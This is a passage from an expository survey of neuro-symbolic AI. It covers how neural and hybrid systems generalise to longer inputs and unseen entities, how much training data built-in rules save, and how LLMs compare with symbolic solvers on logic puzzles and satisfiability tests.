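where $d(u)$ is the distance to junction $u$ and $w(u,v)$ is the length of the road from $u$ to $v$. If the designer builds the minimum into the network, the learned part only has to add. Networks with suitable steps built in worked on larger graphs and with edge lengths outside the training range. This depends on the designer knowing which step the problem needs.

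### Longer inputs

Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy*, trained 20,910 networks on 15 tasks with sequences of up to 40 symbols and tested them on sequences of 41 to 500. The table shows the percentage of output symbols that the best network of each type got right on the longer sequences. Guessing gives 50 percent on these tasks. A stack is a memory in which the network can reach only the top item, while a tape lets it move back and forth between memory cells.

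| Task | Recurrent network | Recurrent network with a stack | Recurrent network with a tape | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the number of 1s odd or even? | 100 | 100 | 100 | 52.0 |
| Reverse a string | 62.0 | 100 | 100 | 62.3 |
| Add two binary numbers | 50.3 | 52.7 | 100 | 54.3 |
| Multiply two binary numbers | 50.0 | 52.7 | 58.5 | 52.2 |

The pattern roughly follows how much memory each task needs. For example, a network cannot reverse a long string unless it can store the whole string. Some networks fitted the training data perfectly and still failed on longer sequences, however much data they were trained on.

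Delétang and colleagues suspected that the transformers failed because of the numbers that encode each symbol's position. In longer inputs, these numbers take values that never occurred in training, as at position 150. Training did not find weights that worked, but the study could not rule out that such weights exist. In the main experiments, the networks also had to answer without a chain of thought.

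In 2026, transformers still had trouble with inputs longer than those they were trained on. *On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that accuracy on addition drops from near perfect to chance once the numbers exceed the training length, and that earlier remedies extended the range by a factor of two or three at most. According to *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026), a larger model or more examples often make little difference. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026) trains models on fewer than 20 binary digits and tests them on 20 to 60. It notes that ordinary transformers struggle with this unless the input contains index hints, which mark each digit's position.

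One way around the problem is to split the reasoning into short segments. In the Sudoku experiments of *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a model reasons in segments and summarises as it goes. The total length of its reasoning varied by orders of magnitude between training and test, but the segments stayed about the same length. The paper acknowledges that generalising in this way is much easier than handling longer inputs.

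*Differentiable Exact Learning* (November 2026) reports by far the largest jump from training length to test length. After training on numbers of at most three digits for addition and five for multiplication, several networks reached the largest sizes tested, 5,000 digits for addition and 1,000 for multiplication. Some calculations ran for tens of millions of steps. Neural networks can therefore learn a procedure that works far beyond the training lengths, but they do not do so reliably. Success depended on the training schedule, further training did not always help, and one type of network could not fit even small training sets of decimal numbers.

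The training examples also fit more than one rule. A program that adds correctly except that it drops any carry into a fifth column gets every sum of three-digit numbers right, but answers 0000 to 9999 + 1. *Differentiable Exact Learning* constructs similarly faulty procedures for binary addition and multiplication that reproduce all the training steps. Something other than the data, such as the design of the network or the training method, has to favour the correct rule.

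An answer can differ from the training data in structure as well as length. Voigt, Habeck and Giesen (*Beyond the Training Distribution*, 2026) trained small transformers to write a formula that reproduces 1,000 pairs of inputs and outputs. When the required function behaved unlike any in training, the models got 13.1 percent right on the first attempt, the same as for familiar behaviour. When the formula itself had an unfamiliar structure, accuracy fell from 18.8 to 13.0 percent. Larger models did better overall, but each further gain of the same size took several times as much computation, and the gap between familiar and unfamiliar structures widened. The models did not use a chain of thought, which might have helped.

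### Entities never seen

Some networks represent each person or object by its own vector, called an embedding, and training adjusts the vectors until they fit the known facts. Take again the family in which Ann is a parent of Bob and Bob is a parent of Carl. One method looks for vectors such that adding the vector for "parent of" to Ann's gives Bob's:

| | Vector |
|---|---|
| Ann | (2, 5) |
| Bob | (2, 3) |
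| Carl | (2, 1) |
| parent of | (0, −2) |
| grandparent of | (0, −4) |

Ann's vector plus the vector for "grandparent of" is (2, 1), which is Carl's vector, so the model correctly predicts that Ann is Carl's grandparent. Suppose we then add the facts that Dora is a parent of Emil and Emil is a parent of Finn. Training has never adjusted the vectors for these three people, so the sum of Dora's vector and "grandparent of" means nothing. The grandparent rule from the section on hand-written systems immediately shows that Dora is Finn's grandparent, because it contains variables and no names.

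This weakness affects only networks that store a separate vector for each entity. Rocha and colleagues discuss two networks that avoid it. GraIL describes a person by the pattern of relations around them, so it can handle a family it has never seen. ESBN keeps its representations of objects in a separate memory and works with abstract labels for them. In both cases, a designer had to remove the dependence on particular entities.

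### Hybrid systems on new problems

In *Neural Logic Machines*, Dong, Mao and colleagues (2019) built the same independence into a model that learns logical rules from examples. The model stores each relation as a table with a truth value between 0 and 1 for every pair of objects. To work out who is whose grandparent, it can look at every group of three people $x$, $y$ and $z$. A small network takes the values of "$x$ is a parent of $y$" and "$y$ is a parent of $z$" and outputs a value near 1 if both are true. For each pair $x$ and $z$, the model then takes the maximum over all $y$, which expresses "there is a $y$ such that". Every group of three uses the same small network, so the number of weights does not depend on the size of the family.

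Dong and colleagues trained these machines on small problems and compared them with a memory network, a neural network that looks up facts in a separate memory.

| Task | Size in training | Size in test | Neural Logic Machine | Memory network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does this person have a father? | 20 people | 100 people | 100% | 59.8% |
| Are two nodes at most four steps apart? | 10 nodes | 50 nodes | 100% | 81.3% |
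| Rearrange stacks of blocks | up to 12 blocks | 50 blocks | 100% | 0% |
| Sort a list of numbers | up to 12 numbers | 50 numbers | 100% | 90% |

These are strong results, although some of the tasks were easier than they look. For sorting, the machine received the outcome of every comparison between two numbers, so even swapping random pairs that are out of order would eventually sort the list. In the path-finding task, the test graphs were larger than those in training, but the paths were not longer. The machines also need symbolic input, and they need much more computation as the number of objects grows, since 100 people form 970,200 ordered groups of three, compared with 6,840 for 20 people. The machines store the rules they learn in their weights, where people cannot read them.

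Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization by Neural-Symbolic Joint Training*, went further by learning the rule and the perception together. The partly learned rule guides the network's training, and the network's predictions help improve the rule. Their two tasks, mentioned in the first section, were adding longer numbers than in training and solving the Tower of Hanoi with more disks.

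The system had to choose the best next move in the Tower of Hanoi, where a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Three disks take 7 moves and ten take 1,023, but the same reasoning works for both. The player finds the largest disk that is not yet in place. All the smaller disks must first go to the spare peg, so the player then reasons about those in the same way. On both tasks, the system generalised better than neural networks trained for comparison. The tasks suit the method because the rule stays the same as the problem grows.

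Having the right symbols does not automatically produce this ability. Shahid and Rothe tested this in *Grounding vs. Compositionality* (April 2026) on images of number puzzles such as Sudoku. Their model, iLTN, extends the Logic Tensor Networks of the previous section. It keeps a table of how likely each digit is in each cell, and at every step it adjusts the table to satisfy the rules better and commits more firmly to some digits. They compared it with a Logic Tensor Network trained to go from the image to the finished puzzle in one step. Both classified about 95 percent of the training digits correctly.

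| Test | iLTN | One-step network |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzles with digits 5 to 9, after training on 0 to 4 | 31 of 50 | 4 of 50 |
| Puzzles with new arithmetic rules | 52% | 22% |
| Hard puzzles, after training on easier ones | 36% | 4% |
| Overall | 51.2% | 11.3% |

In the first test, neither system could name the new digits. However, iLTN represented images of a 7 and an 8 differently enough to tell them apart, which is all the rule "no digit twice in a row" requires.

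Shahid and Rothe conclude that reasoning needs its own training objective. The comparison does not quite isolate the effect of that objective, because the one-step network also lacked the loop that lets iLTN reason in steps. A version of iLTN that received the correct symbols instead of images solved eight fewer puzzles on average than the full system. Shahid and Rothe suggest that learning from uncertain perception made the full system's reasoning more robust. Still, 36 percent on hard puzzles is a low score for a system with a logical component, because an ordinary Sudoku solver needs no training and would solve every standard puzzle if it received the correct digits.

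### Exactness at inference

In September 2026, Rocha and colleagues proposed a criterion meant to explain all these successes and failures. They argue that a system generalises to an input outside its training distribution only if the representation it uses for that input is structurally equivalent to the mechanism that generated the data. The parts of the representation and the ways of combining them must correspond to those of the mechanism, so that the two agree on every input by construction. A formula for $x^2$ meets this condition, unlike a chain of straight line segments that closely follows the curve.

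The criterion concerns only what a system uses when it answers, so a system may find its rule by gradient descent. It also does not require yes-or-no values. An exact calculation of a probability qualifies, whereas a neural network does not qualify just because someone rounds its output to 0 or 1. This separates neuro-symbolic systems that look similar:

| System | What it uses to answer | Does it meet the criterion? |
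|---|---|---|
| Logic Tensor Networks | Neural networks that estimate truth values | No |
| Differentiable inductive logic programming | A rule found by gradient descent and then written out | Yes |
| Tensor Logic with its temperature at zero | Tables of 0s and 1s, combined by multiplication and addition | Yes, for a fixed set of entities |
| DeepProbLog | Exact logic applied to a network's probabilities | Only relative to those probabilities |

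The criterion also implies that an output inherits the weaknesses of every learned approximation between input and answer, but not of those elsewhere in the system. Rocha and colleagues tested networks that first computed a point's distance from the centre exactly and then applied a learned function to it. At new angles, the error stayed at about 0.05, because the distance does not depend on the angle. At new distances, the error rose to 4.88, compared with 2.42 for ordinary networks.

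Errors can also build up from step to step. If each step of a calculation adds an error of up to 0.0001 and doubles the error it receives, the total error after 20 steps can reach about 105, whereas exact steps add no error.

The stronger claim, that equivalence is necessary for generalisation, goes beyond the evidence. Rocha and colleagues acknowledge that it is not a theorem. They would consider it refuted by a differentiable system that relies on a learned approximation yet exactly matches a mechanism that is not piecewise linear, even on test inputs chosen to make the system fail.

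Neural Logic Machines are a difficult case because their small networks are learned approximations that take part in every answer, yet they scored 100 percent on problems several times larger than those in training. A likely reason is that each small network receives only a few values near 0 or 1, and all the relevant combinations already occur in the small families used for training. The arithmetic networks of *Differentiable Exact Learning* are another difficult case.

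If every success counts as proof that a network has in effect learned the exact rule, no result could contradict the criterion. The criterion is also close to a definition if "generalise" means being right on every possible input. If it means doing well on new kinds of input, approximate systems often manage it to some degree. GraIL and iLTN both do so on unseen families, although iLTN belongs to a type of system that fails the criterion. The criterion is more convincing as a guide to where a system is likely to fail than as a condition that every successful system must meet.

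### When the rule does not fit the new setting

A rule that is exact but wrong produces errors consistently. Marra and colleagues warn that incorrect constraints can make a system worse, and that the benefit of encoded knowledge depends on whether it still holds in the new setting.

Suppose a system has learned to read handwritten bills and add them with the ordinary decimal rule. Someone then uses it on British bills from before 1971, when 12 pence made a shilling. Eight pence and seven pence make 1 shilling and 3 pence, but the system writes 5 and carries 1, and it repeats this mistake on every such bill.

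Training on the old bills with the decimal rule would be even worse. A 3 in the pence column and a carry of 1 mean 13 under that rule, so the system would look for readings such as 4 and 9 or 6 and 7. The correct reading, 8 and 7, would get a probability of zero, and training would push the digit reader away from it. But a person who notices the problem can fix it by changing a 10 to a 12 in the rule, with no new examples.

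Systems that discover their own rules depend on the building blocks they search with. Rocha and colleagues gave a search program examples of $\sin(x^2 + y^2)$, and it recovered the formula exactly. After they removed sine from its building blocks, it returned a wrong formula without warning, although the formula's poor fit to the training data would have revealed the problem to anyone who checked.

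A correct rule does not help when the network misreads the symbols, as with the high school students' handwriting. *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models* (2025) compares two ways of supplying symbols to a program. In one, a network learns to read them through the program, as in the previous section. In the other, Google's Gemini, a large general-purpose model, names them without special training. Adding 3 percent random noise to the images reduced the trained networks' accuracy much more than Gemini's. On clean images, some of Gemini's apparent errors were on symbols that were hard to make out, which the trained networks seem to have got right by memorising quirks of the dataset.

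## Learning from few examples

Supplying a rule in advance can reduce the number of training examples needed, because the examples no longer have to eliminate the alternatives that the rule excludes. A standard result in learning theory gives a rough estimate of how many examples this saves.

### Counting the possible rules

Suppose a program has to learn which mushrooms are edible. Each example lists ten yes/no attributes, such as whether the mushroom has gills or a red cap, and whether it is edible. The attributes can combine in $2^{10}$ = 1,024 ways, and a rule marks each combination as edible or not, so there are $2^{1024}$ possible rules. Suppose an expert knows that the correct rule joins conditions with "and", such as "has gills and does not have a red cap". Each attribute is then required, forbidden or irrelevant, which leaves only $3^{10}$ = 59,049 rules.

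For a learner that fits all its examples perfectly, the following number of examples is enough:

$$m \geq \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln|H| + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

Here $m$ is the number of randomly drawn examples, and $|H|$ is the number of rules the learner may choose from. $\varepsilon$ is the largest acceptable error rate on new cases from the same source, and $\delta$ is the acceptable risk of exceeding it. Lecture notes from the University of Wisconsin–Madison credit the bound to Blumer and colleagues (*Occam's razor*, 1987).

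The proof starts with a rule that is wrong in more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of cases. Such a rule has a probability below $1-\varepsilon$ of agreeing with one random example, and below $(1-\varepsilon)^m \le e^{-\varepsilon m}$ of agreeing with all $m$. There are at most $|H|$ such rules, so the probability that any of them fits all the examples is at most $|H|e^{-\varepsilon m}$. Requiring this to be at most $\delta$ and solving for $m$ gives the bound. The proof holds however the learner searches for its rule.

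With $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.05$, the bound gives these numbers:

| Allowed rules | Number of rules | Examples for 10 attributes | Examples for 20 attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | $2^{2^n}$ for $n$ attributes | about 14,300 | about 14.5 million |
| Only "and" combinations | $3^n$ | about 280 | about 500 |

The bound often overstates how many examples are needed. If all 1,024 combinations are equally common, about 3,100 random examples include 95 percent of them, so a learner could memorise the answers. But each extra attribute roughly doubles the number of examples needed for memorising, while adding only 22 to the bound for "and" rules.

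The saving disappears if the true rule is not an "and" combination. Suppose a mushroom is edible when it has gills or a red cap, but not both. If the four combinations are equally common, the best "and" rule is wrong a quarter of the time, however many examples the learner sees. The learner will at least find that no "and" rule fits its data. Harvey Mudd College's lecture slides extend the bound to such cases, but the extended bound only limits how much higher the error can be on new cases than on the training examples.

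The bound is a poor guide to how many examples a neural network needs. The small digit reader from the textbook has 11,935 adjustable numbers. If a computer stores each in 32 bits, the formula gives about 5.3 million examples for a 5 percent error rate, but the network reached that rate with 60,000. Marra and colleagues accordingly describe it as a research hypothesis that logical constraints reduce the data a neural model needs, which has to be tested by experiment.

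### What a network has to cover

When a ReLU network follows a curve with straight pieces, a piece of width $h$ has an error of at most about $h^2 \max|f''|/8$, where $f''$ measures how sharply the curve bends. To bring the error below $\varepsilon$, the width has to shrink in proportion to $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. With $d$ input dimensions, the pieces must be this narrow in every direction, so their number grows in proportion to

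$$\varepsilon^{-d/2}$$

Rocha and colleagues credit Yarotsky with proving matching upper and lower bounds of this form. For an error of 0.01, the formula gives on the order of 10 pieces in one dimension, 100 in two and 10 billion in ten. Because the network needs examples to place all these pieces, Rocha and colleagues think the formula is enough to explain why neural networks need so much data.

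The formula describes the hardest smooth functions, and real tasks can be much easier. An image of a digit has 784 input dimensions, for which the formula gives $10^{784}$ pieces, yet 60,000 images were enough to train a network to recognize digits. Real digits occupy a tiny part of the space of possible images, and a small change to an image rarely changes the digit. The formula applies when a network has no such regularities to use.

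Networks that learn language still need far more data than people do. Even one trillion words of training data is 10,000 times the upper estimate of 100 million words for a human learner. Griffiths and colleagues explain the difference by inductive biases, the assumptions that lead a learner to favour some solutions over others. For example, a learner told that "1, 2 → 3" is valid might expect "3, 4 → 5" because it assumes that the symbols are numbers in order. Another might expect "3, 4 → 3" because it treats the symbol 3 as important. The restriction to "and" rules is also an inductive bias, but a person has stated it explicitly.

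### Characters from a single example

Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 alphabets, became the standard test of learning from one example. In *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction*, Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum (2015) showed people and programs one image of an unfamiliar character, then had them find the same character, drawn by someone else, among 20 from the same alphabet.

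Bayesian program learning represents a character as a small program for drawing it. The program specifies the strokes, the short movements within each stroke, and where each stroke starts relative to earlier ones. The method uses characters from 30 other alphabets, including recordings of the pen movements, to learn which movements are common and how much people's drawings vary. Given a new character, it searches for programs that could have drawn it and chooses the candidate image that best fits those programs. Limiting each character to one stroke raised the error rate from 3.3 to 14.0 percent.

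Neural networks caught up later. In *A Relational Model for One-Shot Classification*, Polis and Ilin (2021) trained a network to compare two images part by part. The table shows the percentage of correct choices after training on 30 alphabets or only five.

| System | 30 alphabets | 5 alphabets |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.5 | |
| Bayesian program learning | 96.7 | 95.8 |
| Image network from 2015 | 86.5 | 76.8 |
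| Polis and Ilin's network | 97.5 | 79.0 |
| The same network, with rotated characters added | 98.3 | 95.1 |

The last row adds copies of each character turned by 90, 180 and 270 degrees, with each copy treated as a new character. Without these copies, the neural network beat the symbolic method on 30 alphabets and fell far behind on five. *The Omniglot challenge* (2019), a progress report by the test's three creators, had already observed that many neural improvements came with easier versions of the task or more background data. *Abstracted Gaussian Prototypes for True One-Shot Concept Learning* (2024) reports that deep learning had become close to optimal on the classification task.

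The Omniglot results are evidence for the value of built-in structure, not for neuro-symbolic systems specifically, because Bayesian program learning does not use a neural network. The method builds in its designers' knowledge that people write characters in strokes. "One example" is also a little misleading for all these systems, which had already learned from at least 146 other characters.

### Questions about pictures

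The Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner (NS-CL) combines neural and symbolic methods. Mao, Gan and colleagues (2019) tested it on CLEVR, a collection of computer-generated pictures of coloured cubes, spheres and cylinders, paired with questions such as "How many cubes are behind the sphere?"

NS-CL detects the objects in the picture, and a network represents each object's colour, shape and other attributes as vectors. A second network translates the question into a program. For the example, the program finds the sphere, selects the objects behind it, keeps the cubes and counts them. A hand-written executor runs each step with probabilities instead of yes/no values, so the error in the final answer can train the vision network by gradient descent. The question network learns by trial and error, with a reward when its program gives the right answer. Training begins with simple questions about single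 objects, and nobody has to label the objects' colours or supply the correct programs.

| System | Accuracy with all training images | Accuracy with 10% of them |
|---|---|---|
| NS-CL | 99.2% | 98.9% |
| MAC, a neural network | 98.9% | 67.3% |
| TbD, a network that follows programs | 99.1% | 54.2% |

NS-CL does not have to learn to count or to select objects, because the executor already does both. This helps only when training data are scarce, and with all 70,000 images the three systems were about equal. The object detector was trained separately on 4,000 pictures with boxes drawn around the objects, which are not counted in the 10 percent. Access to objects does not explain the advantage by itself. When Mao and colleagues gave MAC and TbD object features as input, the two systems reached 51.2 and 52.6 percent accuracy with the small training set.

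The advantage was less clear on photographs, where NS-CL performed about as well as the neural baselines on a set of questions about ordinary scenes. CLEVR's questions come from a small set of operations, so a hand-written language can cover them all, while questions about photographs are much more varied. The survey *Towards a universal language of concepts* (2026) describes the same trade-off, in which a language specialised for one kind of concept makes learning more efficient but less general.

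### Robots that learn from demonstrations

Learning from few examples is useful in robotics because each demonstration takes time. Many recent robots use a vision-language-action model (VLA), a large neural network that receives camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. *The Price Is Not Right* (Duggan, Lorang and colleagues, 2026) compares a VLA called π0 with a neuro-symbolic system at Tufts University. The tests, all in simulation, used a version of the Tower of Hanoi with blocks instead of disks.

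The neuro-symbolic system learned from 50 demonstrations of moving a single block, none of which showed the Tower of Hanoi being solved. People labelled the transitions in a graph of the states before and after each move, and a solver inferred the rules for legal moves from this graph. A symbolic planner then worked out the sequence of moves, and small neural networks carried them out.

The VLA received 300 demonstrations, half of them complete solutions of the three-block puzzle. Each solution takes at least seven moves, so these 150 demonstrations alone contain more than 1,000 moves. Duggan and colleagues trained one version to play the whole game from a single instruction and another to follow a planner's step-by-step instructions, which were always correct.

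| | VLA, one instruction | VLA with planner | Neuro-symbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving one block | 87% | 59.6% | 99% |
| Three blocks | 34% | 0% | 95% |
| Four blocks (not in training) | 0% | 0% | 78% |
| Energy for training | 68.5 MJ | 64.9 MJ | 0.85 MJ |
| Energy per three-block attempt | 7.96 kJ | 6.94 kJ | 0.83 kJ |

Much of the gap on three blocks comes from how reliably each system makes single moves. If each move succeeds independently 87 percent of the time, all seven succeed about 38 percent of the time, close to the VLA's 34 percent. At 99 percent per move, all seven succeed about 93 percent of the time, close to the neuro-symbolic system's 95 percent. The failures were not quite independent, since many occurred early in the game, but Duggan and colleagues also attribute most of them to imprecise movements. The VLA version that was given perfect plans did worst, so planning was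 not its main problem. The experiment therefore shows the benefit of dividing the task into small, well-defined skills as much as that of symbolic reasoning.

The benefit of planning is clearer in the four-block puzzle, which takes 15 moves and has a different first move from the three-block puzzle. The VLAs put the first block on the wrong platform, seemingly repeating the start of the three-block solution they knew.

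The VLA used about 80 times as much energy as the neuro-symbolic system in training and about 10 times as much per attempt. Its training figure covers only its adaptation to this task, since its developers had already trained it on other robot data. Counting that earlier training would widen the gap, although the energy it used can be spread over many tasks. The neuro-symbolic system trained for 34 minutes and can only move blocks.

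*NS-VLA* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) offers a closer comparison because it adds symbolic structure to a VLA without changing the underlying network. It divides an instruction into a sequence of basic actions and tracks which one the robot has reached. With few training demonstrations, the success rate rose from 71.2 to 76.5 percent on a standard benchmark and from 45.4 to 51.8 percent on a harder version with unfamiliar variations. On a real robot, it rose from 40 to 60 percent. The symbolic plan may not account for the whole gain, since the system also kept learning from its own successful attempts. These improvements are much smaller than the Tufts results and probably more typical of what structure adds to a capable network.

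Purely neural systems can also learn to plan from little data. In *Planning with Transformers* (2026), a transformer solved every test problem at each of 20 problem sizes after training on 30 instances. When trained on five instances, its success rate ranged from 72 to 100 percent, depending on problem size. The method relies on a structured format for the model's intermediate computations, which is a form of prior knowledge. Another neural network, the Lattice Deduction Transformer, was trained on only 1,000 puzzles.

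### Examples in the prompt

Large pretrained models provide another way to learn from scarce data, called in-context learning. Someone who wants to sort customer messages can give an LLM three messages labelled "refund" or "delivery", followed by a new one, and the LLM will usually label it correctly. A network trained from scratch on the same three messages would learn almost nothing useful.

An LLM can learn a task from a few examples in its prompt because it has already been pretrained on a large amount of data. Pretraining gives it strong biases about which tasks people are likely to set and how the labels in an example relate to the text, so the examples only have to identify the task. If 1,000 tasks were equally plausible and each example eliminated half of those remaining, ten examples would be enough. Griffiths and colleagues argue that pretraining can give a network the biases that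 learning from few examples requires.

For the user, this removes much of the argument that a neuro-symbolic system needs less data. The main choice is between writing a program for the task and writing a prompt, which can also contain rules. For example, a person can tell an LLM in one sentence that 12 pence make a shilling, although the LLM may not apply the rule correctly every time.

The case is stronger when the task is unlike the pretraining data, or when such data are hard to collect. The VLA in the Tufts experiment was also pretrained, yet 300 demonstrations did not make it reliable at moving blocks. There is much less robot data than text. A company's internal procedures or readings from a newly invented instrument may not appear in any public data.

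Pretraining and symbolic rules can also work together. In *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (2026), a pretrained model that understands images and text picks out the few facts relevant to a household task, and a symbolic planner works out the actions. Without training on the simulators' action interfaces, the system completed 94.5 to 99.5 percent of tasks in one simulator and 90.3 to 97.8 percent in another. It did much better than models that chose each action directly from images, and a small model with the planner was more reliable than a much larger one without it.

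### What the rules cost

Whether a rule is worth supplying depends on how hard the examples are to get. In the mushroom example, the restriction to "and" combinations reduces the bound by about 14,000 examples, which would take 39 hours to label at ten seconds each. If an expert can confirm in an hour that the restriction is correct, it saves most of that work. If confirming it takes a month, or if the labels already exist, the restriction is not worth the trouble. More effort is justified when each example requires a patient in a clinical trial or a crashed robot.

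The human work required also differs. Mao and colleagues had to design a language of operations and write the executor. The boxes for their object detector came with the computer-generated pictures, but someone would have had to draw them on photographs. The Tufts researchers avoided writing the rules of the puzzle, but people still labelled the transitions. Some of this work can be reused, since an executor that can count is useful for every question about number. Other work has to continue for as long as the system is in use, as DEC found with XCON's constantly changing rules.

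Neural networks depend on human knowledge too. Someone decided that a rotated Omniglot character should count as a new one, and people wrote the trillions of words that an LLM learns from. Rocha and colleagues argue that all systems depend on human knowledge, but differ in whether anyone can see and measure that dependence. The hours someone spends writing an addition rule are easy to count, but nobody knows how much of an LLM's ability to add comes from textbooks or from worked examples on websites, or how many hours people spent writing them.

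## Reasoning with and without a symbolic solver

Each logic puzzle has its own rules, stated in ordinary language, so a developer can't build them into a system in advance, as they can with the rule for addition. An LLM can either reason through the clues in a chain of thought or translate them into a formal language and use a symbolic solver to do the reasoning.

### One puzzle, two methods

He and Wang (2025), in *When Do Symbolic Solvers Enhance Reasoning in Large Language Models?*, compared the two methods on several kinds of problem. One of their puzzles is about Arnold, Eric and Peter, who live in houses 1, 2 and 3, from left to right. They all eat different lunches (grilled cheese, spaghetti or pizza) and have different hair colours (blonde, black or brown). There are six clues:

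1. The person with brown hair does not live in house 2.
2. The pizza lover does not live in house 3.
3. The person with brown hair does not live in house 1.
4. Peter lives somewhere to the left of the person with blonde hair.
5. Arnold eats spaghetti.
6. Eric is the pizza lover.

The person with brown hair lives in house 3 (clues 1 and 3), so the person with blonde hair lives in house 1 or 2. Peter lives to the left of the person with blonde hair, so he must be in house 1 and the person with blonde hair in house 2. Eric cannot live in house 3, so he is in house 2 and Arnold is in house 3.

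GPT-4o, an LLM from 2024, began its chain of thought correctly. It put the brown hair in house 3 and noted that neither Eric nor Peter could live there. That leaves two arrangements of Eric and Peter, and GPT-4o put Eric in house 1 and Peter in house 2 as if the clues required it. The blonde hair would then have to be in house 3, where the brown hair already is, so a careful solver would go back and try the other arrangement. This step is called backtracking, and nothing in a chain of thought forces a model to do it.

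LLMs can also misread or drop a constraint. In another puzzle, GPT-4o concluded that Peter could not live in house 3 because a science fiction reader lived there, although Peter could have been that reader.

To use a solver, the LLM writes the puzzle as a list of constraints in which every name stands for a house number:

```
different(Arnold, Eric, Peter)
different(cheese, spaghetti, pizza)
different(blonde, black, brown)
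brown != 2
pizza != 3
brown != 1
Peter < blonde
spaghetti = Arnold
Eric = pizza
```

Each of the first three lines allows 6 orders, so there are 216 possible arrangements. The solver rules out all but the correct one, and it always backtracks when it reaches a contradiction.

The risk is now that the LLM translates the puzzle incorrectly. If it writes `blonde < Peter`, five arrangements satisfy the constraints, all of them wrong, and the solver returns one of them. If it leaves out the third line, nine arrangements fit, including one that puts Eric and Peter where GPT-4o had put them. Both faulty programs run without an error message. A syntax error is less harmful because the solver reports it and the LLM can try again, which He and Wang allowed up to ten times.

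One easy way to check the translation is to have the solver look for a second solution. The puzzle has exactly one, so a second solution shows that the translation is wrong. This check can miss errors. For example, `Peter = blonde - 1` mistranslates clue 4 as "directly to the left" but still gives a single solution, which in this puzzle is the correct one.

A literal translation can be wrong too. The original wording of clue 5 is that Arnold loves the spaghetti eater, which is an accident of the template that generated the puzzle. The LLM has to recognise that Arnold is the spaghetti eater.

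### Search and unstated knowledge

This puzzle comes from ZebraLogic, a collection of 1,000 puzzles. The smallest have two houses and two features per house (such as name and lunch), and the largest have six of each, which allows about $10^{17}$ arrangements. The table shows the percentage of puzzles each method solved.

| Method | Easy puzzles | Hard puzzles | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, chain of thought | 77.9 | 8.9 | 28.2 |
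| GPT-4o with a Python solver | 69.7 | 26.5 | 38.1 |
| GPT-4o with a Python solver and one worked example | 96.4 | 62.1 | 71.7 |
| CodeLlama-13B with a Python solver and one worked example | 74.3 | 20.0 | 35.2 |

CodeLlama-13B, a much smaller and weaker model than GPT-4o, did better with a solver than GPT-4o did with chain of thought. The worked example, which showed GPT-4o how to translate a puzzle one sentence at a time, was about as important as the solver. Without it, GPT-4o tended to write programs that skipped reasoning steps instead of leaving them all to the solver.

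Even the best method's accuracy fell as puzzles grew, from 75 percent on those with four houses and four features to 12.5 percent on those with six of each. Larger puzzles have more clues to translate, and errors compound as they do when a network reads long numbers. Some failures came from running the programs rather than from the LLM, as when GPT-4o's larger programs in Prolog, a logic programming language, ran out of memory.

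The solver had the opposite effect on EntailmentBank, a set of science questions that each come with a list of facts. GPT-4o answered 81.8 percent correctly with a chain of thought and 27.4 percent by writing a Prolog program. One question was which measurement is best expressed in light-years. Its 25 facts include that astronomers use light-years to measure distance and that stars are light-years apart. In its chain of thought, GPT-4o combined these two facts and correctly answered "the distance between stars".

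In the Prolog version, GPT-4o translated all the facts, but the program lacked the rule it needed to connect "located apart" with "distance". Nobody had stated this connection because any reader knows it. GPT-4o also added its own rule that the answer had to measure how far an object moves. The solver followed the rules exactly, and the only answers that fit were "distance moved" and "distance travelled".

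The two results are not fully comparable, because GPT-4o had a worked example for ZebraLogic and none for EntailmentBank. On ZebraLogic, GPT-4o scored 28.9 percent using Prolog without an example, about the same as with chain-of-thought prompting, and 58.8 percent with an example. An example might have helped on EntailmentBank too, although it could not have supplied all the missing common-sense knowledge.

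He and Wang conclude that a solver helps when a problem requires a lot of search and little unstated knowledge. Their arithmetic results roughly fit this. On school word problems, chain-of-thought reasoning scored 94.6 percent and a Python solver without an example scored 87.7 percent. When the problems used much larger numbers, chain-of-thought reasoning scored 69.1 percent and the best solver method scored 78.0 percent.

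In *Non-Interactive Symbolic-Aided Chain-of-Thought for Logical Reasoning*, Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2025) had LLMs write chains of thought in a symbolic notation, with numbered rules and a running list of derived facts, but without a solver. On one set of artificial logic problems, the method raised the accuracy of three small models by 15 to 22 points. It did less well on FOLIO, a set of problems that experts wrote about real-world subjects. An ordinary chain of thought could use facts the problem had left out, such as that the tennis player Djokovic is famous, while the symbolic version kept to the rules it was given.

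The exact percentages from both studies are out of date. GPT-4o and CodeLlama-13B were already old in 2025, and newer models are better at both reasoning and translation.

### Satisfiability tests

Solving a satisfiability problem requires search but almost no unstated knowledge. The task is to determine whether the variables can each be made true or false so that every constraint is met. In the version called 3-SAT, each constraint lists three variables, any of which may have a "not" in front, and at least one of the three must hold.

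An LLM can score well on such problems without solving them. A large random 3-SAT formula almost always has a solution if it has fewer than about 4.26 constraints per variable, and almost never has one above that ratio. A model that always answers "satisfiable" is therefore right about nearly every large random formula below that ratio. In *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs*, Zhang, Chen and Chen (2026) found that most of the 12 models they tested leaned heavily towards this answer.

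They therefore tested the models on matched pairs. They took a formula without a solution and changed it slightly, for example by adding or removing a single "not", so that it had one. The same can be done with two variables:

| Constraints | Solution |
|---|---|
| A or B; A or not B; not A or B; not A or not B | None, because each constraint excludes one of the four combinations |
| A or B; A or not B; not A or B; not A or B | A and B both true |

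A model gets credit only if it judges both formulas in a pair correctly, so always answering "satisfiable" scores 0 percent and random guessing scores 25 percent.

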